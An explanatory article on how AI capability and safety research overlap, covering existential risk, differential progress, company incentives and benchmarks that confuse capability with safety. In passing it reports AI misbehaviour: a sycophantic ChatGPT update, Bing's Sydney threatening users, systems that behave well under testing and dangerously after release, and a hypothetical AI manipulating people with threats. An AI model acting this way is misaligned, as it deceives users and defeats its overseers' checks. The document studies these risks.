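# When making AI useful also makes it safer or more dangerous: the overlap between capability and safety research

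## Safety work, capability work and where they overlap

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often divide their work into capability work and safety work. Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is that AI systems can do more, or do it more cheaply. Safety work is research intended to reduce the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. Much research is both, so people who think AI could one day cause a catastrophe have argued for years about how much safety work companies would pay for anyway, and about whether safety researchers speed up the development that worries them.

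Household robots show the overlap at a small scale, and companies are now moving them into homes. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes Neo, a slow, soft-bodied humanoid from the company 1X that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but still needs help. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the Chinese firm GigaAI has sent a first batch of 100 robots into household testing. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) covers a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids as a cleaning service for cluttered, unpredictable homes.

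Suppose one of these robots gets better at learning what its owner wants. It stops throwing away letters left on the kitchen table, and it checks before moving the medicine. The owner has a better product and the household has fewer accidents, even if the engineers only wanted to increase sales. It is much less clear whether the research behind the improvement lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

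Engineers might train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and gets a numerical score for the results, and a training procedure adjusts the system to collect a higher total over time. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. A good one is hard to write by hand. For example, a robot scored only for a clear table can learn to throw the letters in the bin. Reward learning, also called preference learning, instead infers the reward function from human judgments or behaviour, such as the owner's choice between two attempts at tidying.

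*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classed failures like the binned letters as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and traced some accidents to a wrong objective. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already imagined a mistake of this kind in a far more powerful machine. In his example, people ask a superintelligence (an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans) to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The resemblance between this thought experiment and the robot's minor household mistake is a reason to hope that work on the robot might help with the larger danger, though that depends on many further assumptions.

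### Safety and existential safety

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they reach and how badly they hit each one, and he kept the term for risks that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons doesn't qualify, and neither does a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either, though both would be horrible. An outcome in which humans survive in a permanently stunted form does qualify.

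The household robot's accidents fall in the opposite corner of that grid, which is why the word "safety" causes confusion. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020), separates several terms that many writers had used as near-synonyms. It defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, and the term covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences. AI existential safety is a special case of this, and means preventing AI technology from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. Critch complained that when people conflate the two, they end up discussing extinction in terms of car crashes.

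Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what the people directing it want. Some writers also require that the system succeed. Critch calls the first standard "intent alignment" and the stricter one "impact alignment". A robot that learns its owner's wishes is a nearly pure case of alignment between one person and one machine. Critch thought that most alignment research dealt with this one-to-one case, while the existential risks he found hardest to resolve came from interactions among many people and many systems. A perfectly aligned machine will still do harm if its owner wants it to, and machines that each do what their own owner wants can still conflict with one another.

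The two kinds of safety also demand very different levels of reliability. Critch imagined AI systems performing a million consequential operations, such as taking over a task from a person or starting work in a new setting. If each operation is independently safe with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of 1,000,000. For that chance to be even 55%, *p* has to be at least 99.99994%.

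Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a convenient scale for such figures. An event with success probability *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Critch's threshold comes to a little over six. A robot with four nines would botch about a hundred errands in a million, and its manufacturer could simply pay for a hundred broken plates. Nobody can pay for an extinction, so here a level of failure that would be acceptable in a product is not acceptable at all. (Most errands could not end the world however badly they went, so the demand really falls on some smaller number of operations, and the threshold moves with that number.)

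Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that solutions to present-day safety problems could improve existential safety if they generalise well to more powerful systems. Techniques that work now but fail later could reduce it by giving people a false sense of security. For example, the owner of a household robot can look at a tidied kitchen and judge whether it is right, but a method that depends on such judgements may fail once a system's plans are too long or too strange for anyone to assess.

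### What one piece of research can change

A piece of research can change how safe a given system is, how fast AI capability advances across the field, and how soon and how widely companies deploy AI systems. One of these effects often reduces risk while another increases it, so total risk may not have fallen just because one system is safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rough equation from risk analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where exposure is the extent to which people come into contact with the hazard and the multiplication signs loosely represent interaction. A safety improvement can raise total risk if it increases exposure enough. Hypothetically, if better reward learning halved each robot's yearly chance of a serious accident but also led three times as many households to buy one, each robot would be safer but there would be 50% more accidents. For existential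 risk, the number of machines may matter less than when they are deployed, since earlier deployment leaves less time to prepare.

Anomaly detection comes closest to improving safety without also improving capability. It flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything in a system's training, so that an operator can step in. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it as their running example because researchers can improve it without making the model much better at its ordinary tasks.

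Developers have used reinforcement learning to fit language models to people's preferences in summarising, answering questions and writing code. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on those preferences can make the model more intelligent in general. They see a similar problem with truthfulness, because a model can become more truthful either by becoming more honest or by getting more answers right, and the latter is a capability gain.

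Work on capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause unintended consequences. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, notes that language models get better at avoiding harmful answers as they grow more capable, but may also get better at deceiving people.

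The effect on deployment is easiest to see in work on robustness, which keeps a system reliable when conditions differ from those it trained under. A robot that copes with an unfamiliar kitchen is safer there, and the company can also ship it to more kitchens. Critch expected the industry to use such progress mostly to roll out AI products faster, so he did not think it helped existential safety much. A method that reassures people without fixing anything can even increase deployment without improving safety.

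Critch took a similar view of preference learning, the research behind the household robot, which he scored at one out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety. He thought it would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. He also thought that progress in alignment generally would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He knew this opinion was unpopular, and he accepted the strongest point against it, which is that if people want machines to respect human preferences, including the preference to go on existing, powerful machines may need to understand those preferences in a form they can act on. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who will use the knowledge first, and for what.

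Mixed effects like these are normal. Critch and Krueger reviewed twenty-nine research directions that might help existential safety and discussed the possible side effects of each. They remarked that the result would have been "a very empty document" if they had kept only directions with no potential for harm.

### Differential progress

If nearly every line of research has mixed effects, researchers need a way to compare the good effects with the bad. The usual method goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he developed it by considering the limits of bans. He argued that when a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the ban is on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could wipe out humanity.

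People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception for those made by countries "we identify as responsible".

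Differential progress is a broader version of differential technological development. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it in its entry *Differential progress* as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. Bostrom later broadened "technology" to include institutions, methods and ideas, so the two terms mean nearly the same thing. In AI research, differential progress means advancing safety more than the capabilities that create the danger.

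People who accept the principle can still disagree about which technologies to speed up and which to delay. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with everything else, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Someone who accepts the principle but doubts that reasoning will want to delay superintelligence.

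More recent uses divide AI capabilities more finely. Forethought's research note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limits on AI that can automate AI research, because such AI might make progress extremely fast. It would leave generally beneficial uses, such as cancer screening, unrestricted and have governments pay for AI that helps with forecasting and policy advice. The note also concedes that outsiders might be able to modify a permitted model until it has a prohibited ability.

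For safety researchers, the principle concerns the side effects of their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher who tries to improve a model's score on a safety measure. The new model might improve only on that measure, or it might also become more capable in general. They call this added general capability a capabilities externality, by analogy with economics, where an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction. More broadly, the term covers any speed-up of general AI capability that safety work causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should try to improve the balance between safety and capability, because capability has mixed effects on safety and plenty of other people are already working on it. They do not claim that capability is bad in itself.

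### Krueger's proposal

Three years before that paper, few safety researchers seem to have kept such accounts. David Krueger (2019), in *Project Proposal*, described a degree of consensus that people in AI safety, at least those in mainstream machine learning, need not worry much about how much their projects advanced capabilities, and that newcomers might even do capability research on purpose to build their careers.

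The best argument he knew for this relaxed attitude was that holding back makes little difference, because somebody else will probably do the same work, likely within six months. Krueger mostly agreed. He had avoided ambitious projects in the past out of concern about capabilities, and he always saw someone else carry out the idea soon afterwards.

That evidence comes from a single career, and it doesn't show how much a six-month head start matters. A head start changes little if nobody was waiting for the result, but if other groups needed it before they could take their own next step, the whole field advances sooner, and many such head starts could together speed it up considerably.

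Krueger was bothered that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to evaluate the question thoroughly and systematically. Researchers who want to continue their projects have a motive to find the relaxed view convincing, and each can take comfort that colleagues are not worried either. He suggested that one to four people study the question, for as long as six to 24 months if it proved tractable. They would write practical guidelines on when a safety researcher should be concerned about advancing capabilities, how to judge the size of the concern, and whether it should stop a project or only change how the researcher publishes it.

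Krueger thought a "hit publication" might be worthwhile for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation that kept some of its research secret, even if the publication's ideas advanced capabilities. MIRI had very little credibility among machine-learning researchers at the time, and he believed those researchers' attitudes would be critical for getting good policies on existential risk. He recalled that someone at MIRI disagreed.

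The six-month argument also applies to safety work. If a competitor would soon have found the capability result, a company that needs its household robots to stop breaking things would probably soon have paid for the safety result too. In that case, the safety researcher's work has done less harm and less good than the critics and the researcher expected.

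## Safety that companies would produce anyway

The argument that companies would soon have paid for much safety research themselves is that some failures cost developers money, and developers can see those failures and fix them with ordinary engineering. The fixes therefore arrive even if nobody funds them for safety's sake. By-product safety means safety gains that come from developers wanting better products, without anyone aiming to reduce existential risk. When the household robot throws away its owners' letters, for example, they return it, the company notices, and its engineers retrain the robot.

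Critch made this case in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He could not imagine Uber, Google or Amazon releasing products without asking whether they would still work when conditions changed. He also expected companies to work out how to make one AI system do what one customer wants, because customers pay for that. He thought academics had neglected the problem earlier mostly because AI wasn't yet very profitable.

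In a comment on Critch's post, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future. He said the risk was that low mainly because existing incentives are strong. A 10% chance of catastrophe is still very high, so it matters where the argument from incentives fails.

### Who pays for the failure

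Developers lose money from many failures. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts companies' motives for safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Surgical robots and driverless cars are hardly worth buying unless they are very reliable.

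But the company that could fix a failure most cheaply may not be the one harmed by it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. If a travel agency uses the model as a chatbot and it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, for example, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't. The provider can negotiate a higher access fee for a safer model, but it doesn't capture the full value of the improvement and so may invest too little. Competition, however, tends to make the firms buying access spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. These results are theoretical and concern frequent, low-impact errors. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

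The incentive is weaker still when the harm falls on outsiders. Delaney and colleagues mention apparent collusion between fairly simple fuel-pricing algorithms. A filling station that uses such software earns more and has no reason to complain to the supplier, while motorists pay the difference. Critch compared such harms to pollution, where a driver gets all the benefit of a trip but breathes only a tiny share of the fumes. This was partly why he worried so much about interactions among many people and systems, where often no one in particular is responsible for the harm.

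Rare failures are also easy to neglect. In the "flash crash" of 2010, unexpected interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. If a company worth $50 billion sells a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion a year. But the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million, so its shareholders have about a hundredth of the incentive they should have to prevent the damage. In most years, a competitor that ignores the risk will look more efficient. The gap is even larger for extinction, because no one would be left to hold the company liable.

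### Whether the developer notices

Some failures look like successes to the people checking for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

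OpenAI finished rolling out the April update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. That speed is good evidence for the by-product argument, because OpenAI acted without needing an outside funder. But OpenAI was using satisfaction as a measure of quality, and sycophancy can raise satisfaction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and morals more, although the research also found that such a model could harm their judgement. A milder version of the update might well have stayed in place and been a commercial success.

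Companies can also have reasons to avoid some safety research. Researchers sometimes build "model organisms", simple AI systems with a deliberately induced fault such as deceptiveness, to study the fault and test remedies. Delaney and colleagues point out that this work could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It could also make a company easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew about the danger. A company that writes its own safety tests also has some reason to make them easy to pass.

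*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) extends the worry to products already on sale, arguing that companies may avoid doing research or publicising findings that could hurt adoption. One of its examples is the lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.ai. The plaintiffs allege that bots designed to be addictive encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Lawsuits make harm expensive for companies only after it has happened.

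### Whether ordinary effort is enough

Even when a company pays for a failure and can see it, the fix may cost too much. In Tsoy's model, a firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The constant *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. If β were one half, a firm would need four times as much data to halve the accidents and a hundred times as much to cut them by 90%, which adds one "nine" of reliability. Going from four nines to six would take ten thousand times as much. A profit-seeking firm stops adding data when the next batch would cost more than the accidents it would prevent, which can be well before it has enough for existential safety.

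Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the product less useful. That is reasonable when the data targets offensive language or unqualified advice, but doubtful when it targets power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue them persistently, and Delaney and colleagues note that researchers link those tendencies to dangerous power-seeking. Suppressing them could therefore reduce sales. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to favour methods that already work over ideas that need years of research, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human decides who is right.

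Ordinary product engineering also depends on being able to correct a failure and try again. OpenAI could undo its update because it still had the old version and nothing stopped it from switching back. In the interview, Critch imagined an AI system with enough social skill to win public office and broker deals between nations. Whenever people tried to organise against it, it would divide them again with threats and offers. A less persuasive system could not fail in this way, so engineers would have no earlier failures of this kind to learn from and might be unable to reverse the first one.

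A capable system might also behave well during tests and dangerously afterwards. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road. Regulators could punish Volkswagen once they found out, but people might not have that option with a system that had escaped their control.

A commenter on the essay *Want to win the AGI race?* distinguished safety problems that companies must solve before they can sell their products from problems, often more speculative, that they have little commercial reason to solve. The commenter wanted additional attention to go to the second group. To follow this advice, researchers have to predict which problems belong in that group.

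### Critch's ten research areas

Critch attempted such a prediction in his 2020 post and scored ten research areas on three measures. Helpfulness is how much new results would help existential safety, given how people are likely to use them. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would learn from the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made essentially no allowance for other researchers' opinions.

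| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
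| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Shah's summary of the post attributed the lowest helpfulness scores mainly to the incentives companies already have, but Critch used those incentives chiefly to explain the neglect scores. He rated helpfulness by what people would do with the results. He gave robustness and preference learning 1/10 because he expected companies to use them for faster releases and more appealing products. He added that robustness researchers seldom thought about the wider society their systems would enter.

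Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the reasoning about robustness. He argued that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better robustness methods should make the systems they release more reliable. Critch replied that companies decide when to release a system mainly by its reliability, so better methods mostly lead to earlier releases. Neither offered data, and who is right probably varies by product. A driverless car has to meet a fairly fixed standard of reliability, whereas people will use a chatbot that makes many mistakes.

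Critch gave interpretability and accountability 8/10 because he thought technical research could help existential safety mainly by making regulation feasible. Companies can dismiss a demand for a technique as impossible if it is ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a working version. He expected interpretability to help developers avoid misjudging their own systems. It might also let rival countries check each other's AI well enough to agree on treaties.

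Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do. In discussing it, he compared technology companies with drug companies. Drug companies need authorisation to make synthetic viruses and must submit to outside audits, while technology companies in 2020 could develop almost any algorithm in private. He hoped that researchers who disliked opaque algorithms would come to dislike opaque companies too.

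Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that regulators needed to wait for this research. Medical regulators already require companies to document how they develop and test a product, and they can keep it off the market if the process is not good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to AI companies without any technical breakthrough. This is a good reason to lower both 8s somewhat. There is still a case for interpretability, because a regulator with complete paperwork may be unable to tell whether the tests would catch a system that behaves differently after release.

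### How the neglect forecasts are doing

Critch expected all ten areas to be less neglected in 2030 than in 2020. The best available check is a count by Delaney and colleagues of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The check is imperfect because the number of papers measures attention, while Critch scored progress relative to need. The count also leaves out unpublished work and has no categories for fairness, accountability or computational social choice.

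Preference learning has had the attention he predicted. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 of the 80 papers, more than any other category. By 2026 Tsoy could treat training on human feedback as an ordinary investment that firms make to cut costs. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 suggests the technical problem is much less settled, so a neglect score of zero by 2030 looks too optimistic. Ten papers were on robustness, and companies may have kept further work private because publishing a defence can help attackers.

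Interpretability has grown quickly too, with 19 papers, but it's less clear that the market caused this growth. In 2020 Critch noted that companies weren't yet advertising for "transparency engineers", which he took as a sign that the work was not yet profitable. Google DeepMind now has an interpretability team, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* its leader described a move towards problems that researchers can test on today's models. He said the move was partly influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could tell that it was under evaluation. That work used interpretability for safety testing, whereas Critch had expected companies to want it for faster product development. Anthropic also wrote most of the 19 papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's particular values and history. If so, much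 of the progress came from people inside a company who were worried about AI risk, and it doesn't count as by-product safety.

Agent foundations remains neglected, as Critch forecast. He had estimated that MIRI produced about half of the world's progress in the area, but MIRI has since moved away from it because it doubted that significant results would come in time. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers in "safety by design", a broader category that includes agent foundations.

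The forecast of zero neglect for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, is compatible with the count, which contains no papers on multi-agent safety. A company can become very good at training its own fleet of robots without studying what happens when the fleet meets a competitor's. The count's search rules also missed some related work at DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies' incentives to work on multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design would not grow much. In the interview, Critch had similarly said that the work which stays neglected would be "both hard and not profitable".

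### What difference the work makes

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have found the same fix anyway, an outside researcher who finds it first can take credit only for the fix arriving earlier and for any lasting difference in the fix itself.

Suppose outside researchers discover a method in 2027 that companies would have found in 2029. If no dangerous system appears in those two years, the direct benefit may be close to zero. But if such a system has a 4% chance of appearing, and the method would prevent a catastrophe in a quarter of those cases, the work reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That would be a very large benefit, even though companies would have found the method two years later.

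Outside groups may also do safety work differently from companies. Companies would write safety tests without outside help, but Delaney and colleagues still recommend that governments and philanthropists support such work, in case the companies' tests are too easy. An outside group may publish a method that a company would have kept secret.

Research that nobody else would do has a larger potential impact, but companies with no reason to fund it may also have no reason to use the results, unless a law or public pressure makes them. A funder choosing between a crowded area and a neglected one therefore has to consider whether the results would be used.

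Christiano made the argument about timing in a dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from human comparisons. A critic had argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers' work on it achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the work did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters a great deal, and that most science and engineering has its effect this way. By the critic's logic, building larger language models would also be harmless, since someone else would have built them.

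The reply weakens the dilemma, but it also means that researchers may be to blame for more. If they take credit for producing a safety method a year early, they can't also say that someone else would have done it anyway if the method brought more capable products to market a year early. Christiano accepted that any such harm has to be weighed against the benefits. However, a method might speed up safety by two years and capability by only a few weeks if companies already had a substitute that sold nearly as well.

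## Testing whether a safety gain is just a capability gain

A researcher who claims that a method advances safety more than capability has to measure both. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested starting with two measurements. The first is how much the method improves a safety score, such as how reliably an image model flags pictures unlike anything in its training. The second is how much it changes scores that correlate with general capability, such as the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs.

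A method that raises both safety and capability scores has a capabilities externality, but it can still improve what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how safe a model is relative to how capable it is. More cautious researchers would also try to keep general capability unchanged.

Safety scores often rise as models improve, so a researcher has to beat that trend to show a separate safety gain. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's data, ordinary image models with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at flagging anomalies. A detection method that only matches this trend is no better for safety than a more accurate model would be. Some methods beat the trend without making the model much more accurate, so safety could improve faster than capability in this case.

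Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capability" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. This definition leaves out some of what customers pay for. For example, training a household robot to leave letters alone may not make it any better at reasoning. The training method would then pass the test, but the company may still sell more robots and sell them sooner.

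### Turning many test scores into one

Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements apply to one method at a time. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined the safety tests themselves. They asked which safety benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for scoring models, yield higher scores whenever models become more capable. A developer can train a bigger model, publish its higher score on such a benchmark and describe it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

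Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a matrix *B*, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
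3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by those weights, or (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

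The last step gives the safety benchmark's capabilities correlation. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so 82% means a correlation of 0.82.

The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. In Ren and colleagues' data, the first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had pretraining but no training to hold conversations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found three separate abilities and a larger analysis that found a single general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports the single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models, but adds that this may partly reflect overlap among the popular benchmarks. One number seems good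 enough for sorting models into more and less capable.

### An example with five invented models

The table below gives made-up scores for five models on two capability tests and two safety tests. The myth quiz measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, and the pressure test measures how often it stays honest when it has a reason to lie.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Myth quiz | Pressure test |
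|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 0.0 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 2.0 | 75 | 50 |

The mean score is 40 in mathematics and 70 in reading, and both tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A is 20 points below the mean on each, so its rescaled scores are both −1.41. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, at 0.71 each. A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−1.41) = −2.0.

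When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The myth quiz ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the pressure test, Σ*d*² is 36 and the correlation is −0.8. A company that publicized model E's myth quiz score when releasing the model would be safetywashing, because E is also the model most likely to lie under pressure.

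### What the 2024 models showed

To give a sense of scale, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated anything below 40% as low. These were some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
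|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would probably prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated text that tricks models into harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and harming others in text games | −49.9% |
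| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The models were from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the figures describe that generation.

GPQA can be considered a safety test because its creators hoped researchers would use it to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose answers people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues point out that a method can raise a GPQA score by making the model better at science, so a higher score doesn't show that people have become better at supervising it.

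ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both test machine ethics, but their scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. This is probably because ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI measures what it does when doing wrong would help it win. Ren and colleagues offer this explanation but warn against relying on it without measuring, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability. For example, tests of robustness to deliberately difficult inputs gave very different results. Scores on ANLI, a set of sentences that people wrote to fool older language models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to GCG attacks did not rise with capability. Among image models, the correlation was 97.9% for naturally confusing photographs and −41.8% for photographs with tiny, deliberate changes to their pixels.

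Safetywashing can happen even when a benchmark's creators try to prevent it. BBQ tests for social bias, and the right answer to many of its questions is that there isn't enough information. Its creators also included comparison questions where the text supplies the answer. Scores on these comparison questions correlate with capability at 76.8%, because they mostly require careful reading. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a safety metric.

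The weapons result is nearly true by definition, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. But it shows why total risk can increase while several safety scores improve.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A weather forecaster is accurate if her forecasts are usually right, calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and honest if she reports what she really expects. A forecaster with poor instruments can still be calibrated and honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy.

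TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy. Its 817 questions each invite a popular misconception, and models with more knowledge repeat fewer of them. Among early language models, however, the larger ones did worse because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly, and the trend reversed only with still larger models. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities in one generation of models may therefore not hold in the next.

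For calibration, the choice of metric makes all the difference. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Looking only at the answer the model picks, this score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(*a*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))]

Here E means an average over questions, *c* is the model's confidence in its answer, and *a*(*c*) is the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The first part measures miscalibration. The second part shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right, so it mostly measures accuracy.

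For example, suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always gives 85%. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Lower is better, so the miscalibrated model scores much better. The root mean squared calibration error, which is the square root of the first term in each sum, is 0 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first as better calibrated.

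Real models behave the same way. In Ren and colleagues' language tests, doing well on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, against 20.1% for the calibration error. For image models the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score can still help compare two calibration methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues don't expect researchers to limit it to that use. They note that researchers studying robustness to corrupted images once had metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

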